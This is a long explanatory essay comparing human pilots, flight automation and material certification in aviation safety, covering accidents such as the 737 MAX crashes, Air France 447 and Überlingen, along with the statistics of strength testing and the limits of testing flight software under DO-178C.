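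Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019 even though Boeing had told airlines to turn off the electric trim with the cutout switches, and the crew did. They had left the engines at takeoff power, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from turning the trim wheel by hand. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American and French investigators later criticised the Ethiopian report for including too little about how the crew had flown.

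Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors and to act only once each time the angle gets too steep. The original version activated wrongly on three flights, and the only crew that survived had an extra pilot. This is a poor record for both human adaptability and the software, which endangered all three crews on flights that would otherwise have been ordinary.

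### When the autopilot gives up

The computers did much less harm on Air France Flight 447, but the pilots had to deal with a problem at short notice. The BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes an Airbus A330 cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit, when ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the readings no longer agreed, and the flight computers switched to a mode without stall protection.

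The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet and lost speed. The other co-pilot told him several times to go back down. A stall warning sounded 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and continued for 54 seconds, but neither of them mentioned it. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, but the co-pilot at the controls selected full power and kept pulling up. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up.

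The computers made the stall harder to recognise. They treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, which silenced the stall warning while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the co-pilot pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again, as if he had done the wrong thing.

The aircraft was flyable when the pilots took over. The speed displayed on the captain's side was wrong for only 29 seconds. The BEA simulated the first 54 seconds and found that if the co-pilot had left the controls alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but hardly changed its pitch or altitude. The instructions for this failure were simply to set a standard pitch and engine power, which a computer could do. Some newer airliners can also estimate their airspeed from other sensors. The Airbus autopilot disconnected because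 its designers had left this problem to the crew.

Frozen probes were not a novel condition in themselves. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which similar aircraft lost reliable airspeed readings in the cruise. It found no sign that any crew had followed the procedure, and four crews had not identified the problem, but every aircraft stayed within safe limits. Most of the pilots held the aircraft roughly level, and several chose to descend. The Air France crew did much worse than these crews, so they are a poor guide to how pilots usually perform.

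Airbus and Air France had already begun replacing the probes, and had fitted the new model to a first aircraft two days before the crash. The safety case relied on pilots keeping control and quickly identifying the fault. The BEA concluded that a surprised crew could lose its understanding of the situation so completely that it did neither. The two co-pilots had not practised flying by hand or using the airspeed procedure at high altitude. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying problem in 1983, when she wrote that people get less practice at taking over from automation as it becomes more reliable.

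Comparing pilots with autopilots is unfair to the pilots, because the autopilot disconnects in the hardest cases and the pilots' record includes whatever happens next. A pilotless aircraft would have nobody aboard to take over, so its designers would have to provide for those cases.

### A controller against a collision warning

On the night of 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a human overruled a correct instruction from a computer. A Russian Tupolev with 69 people aboard, most of them children, and a DHL cargo jet with two pilots were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, a collision warning system that exchanges signals directly with other aircraft. If two aircraft get too close, TCAS tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

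The controller in Zurich was working two screens alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the display that should have alerted him to the conflict, as well as his main telephone lines. German controllers saw the danger but could not get through to him. With 43 seconds left, he noticed the conflict himself and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. One of the Tupolev's co-pilots pointed out the contradiction, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The DHL crew also descended, as TCAS had told them to, and the aircraft collided, killing everyone on board both. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have missed each other.

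The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, and he had less information than the two computers. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, reported in 2004 that the rules were also incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew had a few seconds to choose between the controller and TCAS, without clear guidance on which to follow.

Since 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations' aviation agency, has told pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to a TCAS instruction. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the crew says the conflict is over. On some newer Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the avoiding manoeuvre itself.

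Computers are well suited to preventing midair collisions because the problem is narrow, the relevant facts are easy to measure, and there is too little time for discussion. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) was designed for two aircraft on a collision course, but it couldn't make a crew follow its instructions. Passengers can reasonably want a person in charge of unforeseen situations and still want the computer's instructions to take priority when two aircraft are about to collide.

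### What "80% human error" counts

When supporters of pilotless aircraft say that human error causes about 80% of accidents, they have in mind accidents like Überlingen and Flight 447. The aviation news site The Air Current describes a white paper by Wisk, a Boeing-backed company developing a pilotless air taxi. Wisk cited a Boeing finding that machines caused 80% of accidents in the early days of flight and that humans now cause 80%. It argued that autonomous systems would help eliminate human errors.

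Boeing's 80% figure includes mistakes by air traffic controllers and mechanics as well as pilots, so removing the pilot could not prevent all of those accidents. It is also a share of accidents and does not measure how often people make mistakes. Suppose early airliners had 100 accidents per million flights, 80 from mechanical failures and 20 from human error. If better engineering cut the mechanical accidents to 1 and better training cut the human ones to 4, humans would cause 80% of the remaining accidents but a fifth as many as before.

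The figure also depends on where investigators stop looking for causes. The BEA's list of causes for Flight 447 includes the co-pilot's control inputs, so the crash could be counted as pilot error. But in May 2026 an appeals court in Paris convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. Airbus (2026) announced an appeal and said the ruling contradicts the prosecutors' submissions and a 2019 decision to dismiss the case. Courts and safety investigations have different purposes, but classifying this accident as either "human" or "machine" error would be open to dispute.

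Software errors are also human errors, made earlier by people on the ground. People wrote the 1.2-second rule on the Qantas aircraft and decided that MCAS should depend on one sensor. A pilotless aircraft would still have designers, mechanics and controllers, but no pilot to catch their mistakes.

Carmakers have made a similar argument. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, used to state on its website that driver error caused 94% of serious crashes, and companies developing self-driving cars repeated the figure. NHTSA removed it in 2022, partly under pressure from Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB.

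Still, pilots make fatal mistakes that a computer would not. In 2020 a helicopter pilot near Los Angeles flew into cloud, became disoriented and crashed, killing all nine people aboard, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant. An autonomous helicopter would presumably not have become disoriented. But as The Air Current points out, the pilot was also under pressure to finish the trip, and helicopters had no practical routes for flying on instruments. This kind of automation has more to offer small aircraft than airliners, because small aircraft crash far more often and airline accidents are already so rare that 80% of them is a very small number.

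### Faults that crews correct

Accident statistics leave out flights on which something broke and the crew dealt with it. Jon Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at NASA's Langley Research Center, tried to estimate how often this happens. According to The Air Current, he used line operations safety audits, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on normal flights and record what the crew does. Pilots handled an aircraft malfunction on 20% of those flights. From this, he extrapolated that pilots step in more than 157,000 times for every accident to which pilot error contributes. Holbrook concluded that people "contribute to safety far more than they reduce safety".

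Most of the 157,000 interventions probably did not save anyone's life. Many malfunctions are minor, such as a failed display or the loss of a pump that has a spare, and others have a standard fix that software could carry out. But Holbrook's conclusion would hold if even a very few of them were serious. If one intervention in 157,000 prevented an accident that the software could not have prevented, pilots would prevent as many accidents as their errors cause. At any higher rate, they would prevent more than they cause. Nobody has measured the rate, and it will fall as engineers build systems that handle more faults.

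The same correction applies to automation, because nobody counts the gusts an autopilot smooths out or the stalls that flight computers prevent. A fair comparison would have to count the successes of pilots and software separately, which is hard because they work together on every flight.

In *Fully autonomous planes could be coming to a flight near you* (Ambrosi, 2024), the president of the US pilots' union gives two recent examples of near misses serious enough to make the news. One is Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, which lost a panel from its side in January 2024 and landed safely. It is the weaker example because pilots have a well-practised response to a sudden loss of cabin pressure, and some aircraft can already make the emergency descent automatically.

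In February 2023, a FedEx Boeing 767 was approaching Austin, Texas, in dense fog, with its autopilot set to make the landing, when a controller cleared a Southwest Airlines jet to take off from the same runway. The FedEx first officer saw the other aircraft's lights through the fog, and the crew climbed away, missing it by less than 200 feet. Autopilots have their clearest advantage in fog, and this one was flying accurately, but towards a runway that another aircraft was using. No system aboard would have stopped the landing. Ground radar at the airport might have warned the controller in time, but Austin didn't have it, so a pilot was the only safeguard that morning.

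### Tired crews

Pilots can catch such problems only if they are awake. In October 2026 the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions, published a survey of about 7,200 European pilots. Daleo (2026) reports in *Survey* that more than three-quarters had experienced microsleeps, which last a few seconds, while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. The problem had not improved since 2023. Many said they flew while fatigued and feared punishment if they reported it.

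The ECA wants stricter management of fatigue, so it benefits from a high figure. The 7,200 respondents were volunteers, not a random sample, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer. But pilots have little reason to invent something so embarrassing, and even if the true share were half as large, many airline pilots would be nodding off at work every month.

On most flights a microsleep has no consequences, because the autopilot keeps flying and the other pilot is probably awake. It matters when the autopilot disconnects without warning. The Air France co-pilots had 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning, and someone who had just woken would need part of that time to understand where they were. Automation also makes microsleeps more likely by giving pilots long, quiet hours.

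Fatigue is a good argument for giving computers the monotonous work, which they already do, but a weaker one for removing the pilots. It is a strong argument against flying with one pilot, because no other pilot would be awake if that pilot fell asleep. Airlines could also reduce fatigue without changing the aircraft, by scheduling shorter duties and letting pilots report tiredness without fear of punishment.

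## How metals, composites and fuel are certified

Hardly anyone refuses to fly because they distrust an airliner's metal or fuel, and most passengers have probably never thought about either. Yet nobody aboard can inspect an engine disk in flight, and fuel, unlike a pilot, can't die in a crash. Distrusting only the software makes sense if engineers can show that a wing or a tank of fuel is safe in a way that they can't for software. That depends on how they test materials, and on whether the materials have been as reliable as people assume.

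### Strength values

Two pieces of the same alloy are never equally strong, because their chemistry, heat treatment and grain differ slightly. Engineers have to break a piece to measure its strength, so they break a sample of pieces and use statistics to choose a strength that nearly all the rest will exceed. With 95% confidence, at least 99% of the material is stronger than its A-basis value, and at least 90% is stronger than its B-basis value.

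The US rule *Material strength properties and material design values*, in the eCFR, applies the 99% level where one part carries a load alone and its failure would cause the structure to fail. It applies the 90% level where neighbouring parts could take over the load. Designers may use a higher value if they test a specimen of every item before use.

The 95% describes how often the method works. If many laboratories each tested their own random sample and calculated an A-basis value, about 95% of them would get a value that at least 99% of the material exceeds. The National Academies' *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) explains the same technique, called a tolerance bound, for body armour manufacturers, who also can't test every unit.

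Suppose a laboratory breaks 30 specimens and finds a mean strength of 500 megapascals (MPa, a measure of force per unit of area) with a standard deviation of 10 MPa. If strengths follow a bell curve, and if those two figures were exactly right for all the material, 99% of it would be stronger than 500 − 2.33 × 10, or 477 MPa. But 30 specimens give only estimates, so statisticians use a larger multiplier. For 30 specimens it is 3.06 for the A-basis value and 1.78 for the B-basis value:

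- A-basis: 500 − 3.06 × 10 ≈ 469 MPa
- B-basis: 500 − 1.78 × 10 ≈ 482 MPa

The drop from 477 to 469 MPa comes from testing so few specimens. With ten specimens, the multiplier would be 3.98 and the A-basis value would fall to 460 MPa.

The weakest of 30 specimens would typically break at about 480 MPa, so the A-basis value of 469 MPa is probably lower than any strength the laboratory measured. Calculating it requires assuming that strengths below the measured range still follow a bell curve. If the alloy had more very weak pieces than the curve predicts, 469 MPa could be too high.

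### The zero-failure rule

Engineers don't have to assume that strength follows a bell curve if they test more pieces. Suppose they load each piece to a fixed level and record only whether it holds. If exactly 99% of all pieces would pass, the chance that two random pieces both pass is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance that 299 all pass is 0.99 to the power 299, or 0.0495. If fewer than 99% would pass, the chance of 299 passes is even lower. So when all 299 pass, either at least 99% of all pieces would pass or the laboratory got a lucky result that had less than a 1 in 20 chance of happening. Engineers call this 95% confidence.

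Showing with 95% confidence that at least 99% of specimens would pass takes 299 specimens if none fail. With 298, the chance that all of them pass when the true share is only 99% is slightly over 0.05. Showing that 90% would pass takes only 29. A single failure raises the requirement for 99% from 299 specimens to 473. The ISO standard *Statistical interpretation of data* (2013) includes distribution-free methods like this one for use when the shape of the distribution is unknown.

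As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free tests needed is 3 divided by the failure rate that engineers want to rule out. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion therefore takes 3 billion tests, an obstacle that software testers also face. The rule also assumes that the specimens are a random sample of the pieces that will fly, which calculation alone cannot confirm.

### Margins, fatigue and inspection

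A guarantee that covers 99% of pieces is only the first layer of protection for an aircraft. Designers also work out the limit load, the greatest load they expect in service. For an airliner's wing, this usually comes from a pull-up at 2.5 times the force of gravity. The structure must hold 1.5 times that load for three seconds without breaking.

With an A-basis value of 469 MPa, a part may therefore carry no more than 469 ÷ 1.5, or 313 MPa, at the limit load. A piece weak enough to break at 313 MPa would be almost 19 standard deviations below the average of 500, and ordinary variation doesn't produce such pieces. Nearly all of the 1% that fall below the A-basis value are only slightly weak and still safe. When a part breaks in service, the cause is usually something other than ordinary variation.

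Manufacturers check their calculations by bending a complete wing. In 1995, the Boeing 777's wing broke at 1.54 times the limit load. In 2006, the Airbus A380's wing broke at about 1.47 times the limit load, just short of the required 1.5, and Airbus strengthened it.

Metal that holds a heavy load once can still crack under thousands of lighter ones, which engineers call fatigue. To test for it, manufacturers put a whole airframe in a rig and simulate repeated flights. Boeing put a 787 with a design life of 44,000 flights through 165,000 simulated ones. For engine disks, the spinning hubs that hold the blades, manufacturers rely more on calculation, and the permitted life is only a fraction of the calculated one. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), on a disk that failed in flight, describes how General Electric calculated that a flawless fan disk would last at least 54,000 flights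 before it began to crack. The FAA allowed a third of that, 18,000.

A newer approach, damage tolerance, assumes that the part already contains a flaw just too small to find. Engineers calculate how many flights it would take for the flaw to grow until the part broke, and schedule inspections before then. For the type of disk that failed, General Electric estimated that a corner crack of 0.2 inches, about the smallest that a scan of the assembled engine would flag, would break the disk in about 650 flights. After the accident, airlines had to scan many of these disks at least every 500 flights until they could do a more thorough inspection. That schedule guaranteed only one chance to catch such a crack before the disk broke.

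These figures hold only if the factory keeps making the material the way it made the specimens. Manufacturers therefore fix the recipe, the melting method and the heat treatment, test pieces from each batch, and keep records that link every part to its batch. Process control matters even more for composites such as carbon fibre in resin, because the material forms as the part cures, whereas aluminium reaches the aircraft factory already made. A faulty oven can therefore make a weak part from good ingredients. *MIL-HDBK-17-1F*, a US military handbook on composites, includes a test for whether batches differ too much to treat as one population.

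A dropped tool can separate the layers inside a composite panel and leave a dent too faint to see, so manufacturers have to show that a panel with such damage still holds 1.5 times the limit load. They first test hundreds or thousands of small specimens, some of them hot and damp, then joints and larger sections, and finally the airframe.

### Why a few test points are enough

A laboratory that tests an alloy at −55 °C, 20 °C and 80 °C can predict how it will behave at 47 °C without testing it there. The alloy's strength comes from the combined behaviour of an enormous number of atoms and grains, which changes only a little when the temperature changes a little. No mechanism would make the alloy weak at 47 °C but strong at 46 °C and 48 °C. Similarly, a wing that holds 1.5 times the limit load will also hold 1.2 times the limit load.

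Some material properties change abruptly. For example, some steels turn brittle in the cold, and resins soften above a certain temperature. Physicists understand why and know roughly which conditions cause these changes, so laboratories run extra tests around those conditions. Engineers can therefore trust a short list of tests as long as they know which physical effects matter.

### Jet fuel

Crude oil differs from one field to the next, so the fuel standards mostly set limits on the fuel's properties instead of specifying an exact composition. The table gives three of the limits for Jet A-1, the usual airliner fuel outside the United States. American Jet A differs mainly in its freezing point, which may be as high as −40 °C.

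| Property | Limit for Jet A-1 | What the limit is for |
|---|---|---|
| Flash point | At least 38 °C | Vapour above the fuel is hard to ignite on the ground |
| Freezing point | No higher than −47 °C | Wax crystals don't block the fuel pipes during a cold cruise |
| Density at 15 °C | 775 to 840 kg per cubic metre | Crews can convert volume to weight, and engines get the flow they expect |

The refinery tests every batch of fuel and issues a certificate. Pipelines and ships also carry other products, so suppliers check the fuel again on the way to the airport. If its density has changed by more than about 3 kg per cubic metre, they suspect contamination. Sampling works better for fuel than for metal because liquids mix. A few samples from the top, middle and bottom of a tank represent all the fuel in it, while a piece cut from one end of a billet may miss a flaw at the other end.

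A new fuel, such as one made from used cooking oil, has to pass more than the batch tests. Under the procedure of ASTM International, the standards body that publishes the main American specification, a producer shows that the fuel meets the ordinary limits. Laboratories then measure properties that those limits don't cover because petroleum kerosene has always had them, such as the ability to swell rubber seals. The fuel then goes through tests in pumps and combustors, and in a whole engine if the manufacturers think it necessary. Engine and aircraft manufacturers review the results before ASTM's members vote on whether to approve the fuel.

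An approval covers one way of making the fuel and usually caps its share of a blend, at 50% for many types. The cap exists partly because many of these fuels lack aromatics, the compounds that swell the seals. Engineers evidently know that the batch limits don't specify everything a fuel must do. To approve an unfamiliar fuel safely, they have to think of everything the old fuel did that was never specified.

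### A flaw in a titanium disk

On 19 July 1989, the fan disk of the tail engine on United Airlines Flight 232 burst over Iowa, after about 15,500 of its permitted 18,000 flights. The debris and the force of the failure disabled all three of the hydraulic systems that moved the DC-10's control surfaces. The crew steered with the two remaining engines while an off-duty instructor helped by working the throttles. The plane crashed at Sioux City's airport. Of the 296 people aboard, 111 died, and another died a month later. The NTSB judged that a safe landing had been virtually impossible.

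The disk contained a hard, brittle spot that formed when the titanium was molten. It cracked early in the disk's life, and the crack grew with every flight. The calculation of 54,000 flights was for flawless metal, so it didn't apply to this disk. The disk passed four inspections during manufacture. General Electric etched the surface with acid to reveal flaws before the final machining, and the NTSB concluded that the same test on the finished disk would have exposed the brittle spot.

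United then inspected the disk six times. At the last inspection, 760 flights before the crash, the crack was about half an inch long, and investigators later found traces of the inspection dye inside it. The inspector may have missed it because the disk hung from a cable that hid part of the surface, or because cracks rarely appeared in that area.

Like this flaw, a programmer's mistake is there from the first day and may do no harm for years. The calculation was sound but addressed to the wrong question, like a check of software against a specification that leaves out the case that matters. The three hydraulic systems backed one another up only until one event disabled them all, just as identical computers fail together when one input defeats the program they share.

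After the accident, manufacturers improved the melting and inspection of titanium, and in 2007 the FAA began to require damage tolerance for these engine parts. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance for Material Anomalies in Titanium Life-Limited Turbine Engine Rotors* (2023) sets a target of no more than one failure from a flaw in the titanium per billion flights for each part, and five for each engine. The FAA chose the most demanding levels it thought achievable, so the target doesn't measure how much risk passengers would accept.

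The agency reports that since 1990, no titanium engine rotor has cracked or broken because of this kind of flaw. Airliners have made more than half a billion flights since then, nearly all with at least two engines, so the record covers over a billion engine flights. By the zero-failure rule, the true failure rate is probably below three per billion, which is within the target for an engine. But the record covers only one kind of flaw. In 2017, a titanium fan hub on an Air France A380 broke apart over Greenland because of a different kind of fatigue cracking, and the crew landed safely in Canada.

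### Ice from good fuel

On 17 January 2008, British Airways Flight 38, a Boeing 777 from Beijing, was on final approach to Heathrow when the automatic throttle commanded more thrust. According to the FAA's *Boeing 777-236ER*, the right engine lost thrust at 720 feet and the left engine about seven seconds later. The aircraft hit the ground short of the runway. AeroSafety World (2010) reports one serious injury and 46 minor ones among the 152 people aboard.

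The fuel met the Jet A-1 standard and stayed well above its freezing point throughout the flight. But all jet fuel contains a little water. Ice from that water had probably collected in the fuel pipes during the long, cold cruise, broken loose, and blocked the heat exchangers, where hot engine oil warms the fuel. The freezing-point limit is meant to keep wax from forming in the fuel, so it gave no protection against ice.

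The Independent's *Ice 'probable cause' of Heathrow crash-landing* quotes the British investigators, the AAIB, as saying that the certification rules had not covered the risk because it was "unrecognised at that time". Research in the 1950s had found that ice could form in fuel systems, but not that it could build up and then come loose all at once. Ice crystals also stick best within a particular range of temperatures, so a test at the coldest extreme could have missed the worst case. Engineers who test at a few points can safely assume a smooth curve between them only if they have thought of every effect that could bend it.

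Of the four failures, this one is the most like a software fault. Nothing was broken, and the fuel, pipes and heat exchangers all met their specifications. The engines failed because of a sequence of events that nobody had tested. The two engines, which had the same design and were fed similarly icy fuel, failed within seconds of each other, so the second engine did not provide a backup.

The AAIB's *Interim Report 2* describes a later case in which ice probably cut the power of an engine on another 777. The crew recovered by following a procedure introduced after the Heathrow accident, and landed normally at Atlanta. The AAIB recommended that Boeing and Rolls-Royce redesign the system and that regulators review their rules on ice.

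### Contaminated metal powder

Manufacturers make the hottest disks in modern jet engines by pressing and forging nickel alloy powder, which makes them stronger than casting would. A speck of foreign material in the powder can start a crack. According to an FAA notice, a flaw of this kind broke a compressor rotor in a Pratt & Whitney engine, and the crew abandoned the takeoff. Parts from certain production runs could fail much earlier than engineers had calculated. Pratt & Whitney announced in 2023 that it would have to remove and inspect more than 1,000 engines from the Airbus A320neo family, and its parent company expected to pay airlines about $700 million in compensation in 2026, according to the Hartford Business Journal. BNN Bloomberg's *Airlines get grounded jets flying again, but engine bills linger* (2026) reports that groundings fell by 25% in the first half of that year.

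Strength values can't protect against this kind of contamination, because they describe the powder that the factory sampled, and a contaminated run is a different population. One mistake in the process affected many engines at once, as a programming mistake affects every aircraft with the same software. It could have put faulty parts in both engines of one aircraft.

But metal parts differ from one another, so inspectors can separate good parts from bad ones. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney RTX Corporation* (2026) orders repeated ultrasonic scans of four parts in an older engine type that powers some Boeing 777s. The scans cost about $1,600 for each of the 124 engines on American aircraft, while replacing a single part costs up to $910,850. One member of the public asked the agency to look at more parts, and the FAA replied that the manufacturer had identified all those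 at risk. The manufacturer may have done so, but the FAA's orders have expanded from two turbine disks in 2022 to compressor parts and then to older engines. Another company's engines are also affected. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; General Electric Company Engines* (2026) requires airlines to replace turbine disks made from powder that may contain iron.

### False papers

Inspectors can find a bad batch only if the records show which parts came from it. The NTSB found that another disk had carried the same serial number as the one on Flight 232, and that General Electric's computer list gave two different sources for the metal. The investigators attributed these discrepancies to poor record-keeping. A recall by serial number might therefore have left dangerous disks in service.

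Other records have been deliberately falsified. In 2024, the FAA began investigating titanium with counterfeit certificates that had reached Boeing and Airbus aircraft through the parts manufacturer Spirit AeroSystems. The problem emerged after a supplier noticed small holes in the metal. Spirit said that more than 1,000 tests had confirmed the metal's properties, but it could not confirm that the mill had used the approved process.

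If those had been 1,000 random specimens and all had passed, the zero-failure rule would show that at least 99.7% of the metal was strong enough. That is much less reassuring for an engine disk than for a bracket. Brittle spots like the one in the United disk are so rare that 1,000 strength tests would almost certainly miss them. Protection against them therefore depends on how the mill melted the metal, and a certificate is often the only evidence of that.

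Regulators also rely on records when they approve software, because they judge it largely by how its developers wrote, reviewed and tested it. A false test report would mislead them just as a false certificate misleads an aircraft manufacturer. A laboratory can at least check suspect titanium by cutting off a piece and measuring its strength.

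## Why flight software cannot be tested the same way

Engineers cannot measure a program's strength as they would a metal part's, but they can run it for a long time and count how often it fails. This works if the program is allowed to fail once a month. If a failure could destroy an airliner, failures must be so rare that the test would take impossibly long. Engineers can trust metal after a few tests because parts are built with safety margins and metal responds smoothly to changes in load, but software has no equivalent of either.

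### Three billion hours

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each may happen only about once in a billion hours, which is the target for catastrophic failures. The 100 is an assumption, not a count for any particular aircraft.

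Under the zero-failure rule, it takes about 3 billion flight hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that software fails less than once per billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying non-stop would need about 342 years to log those hours (3,000,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 8,760)). Strictly, any change to the software would restart the count.

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing software to the standard flight requires would take too long. They calculated how long testers would expect to wait for the first failure if the software had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing over a ten-hour flight. The wait would be about 114,000 years with ten copies running and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

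Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if engineers know nothing about a program beforehand and it runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is roughly *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*). After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand is only a half, and the chance of a billion more is about one in a million. Engineers usually do know something beforehand, such as how carefully the programmers worked, and that can raise the estimate, but their confidence then comes mostly from a judgement about the programmers.

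Extrapolating from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers fix faults can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs at first and on 0.08% by the end. On that trend, the program would meet their target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing.

A stronger objection is that computing has become cheap. Butler and Finelli thought cost rarely allowed more than ten test systems, because they had complete flight computers in mind. A company could now run 3 billion simulated hours on a million processors in about four months, even if the simulation ran no faster than real time. But those hours count under the rule only if conditions occur in them as often as in real flying. Mass simulation is good for finding faults, but it gives a poor estimate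 of how often novel conditions will expose one, because a simulator contains only the conditions its programmers thought of. One written before 2008 would not have shown ice breaking loose in a 777's fuel pipes.

### Why software has no safety margin

In 2015, the FAA ordered airlines to switch the electrical power on their Boeing 787s off and on again at regular intervals. Boeing had found in the laboratory that a counter in the computers controlling the generators would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, and each computer would then shut down its generator. The counter probably added one every hundredth of a second and could hold numbers up to 2,147,483,647, a limit it would reach after 248½ days. If all four main computers had been started at the same time, their generators would all have shut down at once, and the aircraft would have lost its main electrical supply, possibly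 in flight.

Those computers worked exactly the same on day 247 as on day 1. Unlike a growing crack in an engine disk, the problem with the counter would not have shown up in a normal check of the generators.

Engineers also can't test a program at the equivalent of 1.5 times the limit load, because a program that gives the right answer for one set of inputs may give a wildly wrong one for a slightly different set. Ten sensor readings of 16 bits each can combine in about 10<sup>48</sup> ways. Testers try the extremes of each reading, but a combination of ordinary values, or their timing, can also trigger a fault, as with the two data spikes 1.2 seconds apart on Qantas Flight 72.

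Spare copies protect an aircraft against a computer that breaks, but not against a fault in a program that all the copies run. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost this way in June 1996. Its guidance computers used software from the slower Ariane 4. On that rocket, a number related to horizontal speed could never exceed 32,767, the most that its place in memory could hold, but on Ariane 5 it did so about 37 seconds into the flight. The backup computer had failed a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. Testing the guidance system with Ariane 5's flight path would have found the fault, but nobody had done so because the engineers thought it unnecessary for software that had worked so well before.

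One remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same job and let the computers vote, but how much this helps depends on whether the programs' failures are related. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and their failures are unrelated, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs, or about once in 100 million hours at one run per second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the failures are related, the rate of two failing together could be anything from zero to about one in 100 hours.

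Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and more than one version failed on the same input far more often than chance would explain. Those programs failed about seven times in 10,000 runs, so the result may not apply to much more reliable software. Experiments can't settle this, because very reliable versions would almost never fail during the test.

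A second, different program is still useful, and the argument for it need not assume that the two programs' failures are unrelated. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, build on earlier work by Littlewood and Rushby about pairing a complex program with one simple enough that it may contain no faults. If the complex program fails once in 100,000 uses, and there is one chance in 1,000 that the simple one has any fault, the pair fails at most about once in 100 million uses. The one chance in 1,000 is a judgement that no test can confirm, but judging whether a short program is free of faults is much easier than measuring how rarely a long one fails.

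### What regulators accept instead

The FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), explains how manufacturers can show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable and that no single failure can cause one. For hardware, engineers can combine the measured failure rates of parts. They have no such rate for software, so regulators look at how rigorously the developers worked. The 2024 revision also follows a 2020 law in which Congress called for manufacturers to document how quickly they expect pilots to respond to failures. Congress passed the law after Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses to MCAS had proved wrong.

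Developers follow DO-178C, a standard that an American and a European industry body wrote together. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), an analysis of the standard by NASA researchers for the FAA, dates the first version to 1982, a complete rewrite to 1992 and regulators' recognition of the current version to 2013. Developers first work out the worst effect that a software error could have on the aircraft, which sets the software's level. The table gives the number of objectives for the higher levels, as listed by Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools, and the usual figure for level D.

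| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement, every decision both ways, and every condition within a decision |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 69 | Every statement and every decision both ways |
| C | Discomfort or injuries, or much more work for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
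| D | Slight inconvenience | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

The levels don't stand for failure rates. The committee that wrote the 1992 version looked for a way to estimate the chance of an error remaining after all the checks, but found no method whose numbers it could trust. Level A software gets more scrutiny than level C software, so it is reasonable to expect fewer errors, but nobody can say how many fewer.

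When an airliner lands, panels called ground spoilers rise from the wings to reduce lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. They must never all rise fully in flight. Suppose the specification lets them rise only if both main landing-gear legs are compressed or the wheels are spinning fast. Under DO-178C, developers link this requirement, like every other, to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. This practice, called requirements tracing, exposes requirements that nobody implemented and code that serves no requirement.

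Testers then measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code their tests exercise. The spoiler decision has three conditions, which can combine in eight ways. Running the statement that raises the spoilers takes one test, and making the decision go both ways takes two. At level A, the testers must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests do this:

- Both legs compressed, wheels slow. The spoilers rise.
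- Only the right leg compressed, wheels slow. They stay down.
- Only the left leg compressed, wheels slow. They stay down.
- Only the left leg compressed, wheels fast. They rise.

A decision with 20 conditions may need only 21 tests instead of about a million. NASA requires this kind of coverage for its own safety-critical software, and its handbook lists car and nuclear standards that call for it too. Critics object that it is very expensive and that studies have not established how many extra faults it catches.

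The process seems to have worked better than anyone could have shown in advance. *Design for Validation*, a paper on designing systems that engineers can check rigorously, reports that a senior official at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitted that the agency could not fully verify the software of the first A320s. The A320 family has since flown several hundred million hours, and investigators have not blamed any of its fatal crashes on flight-control software that departed from its specification. By the zero-failure rule, that supports a rate of such crashes below roughly one in 100 million hours. This is a very good record, though it covers many software versions and still falls short of the target. It also leaves out cases in which the software followed a specification that was wrong.

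### Proof, and a wrong specification

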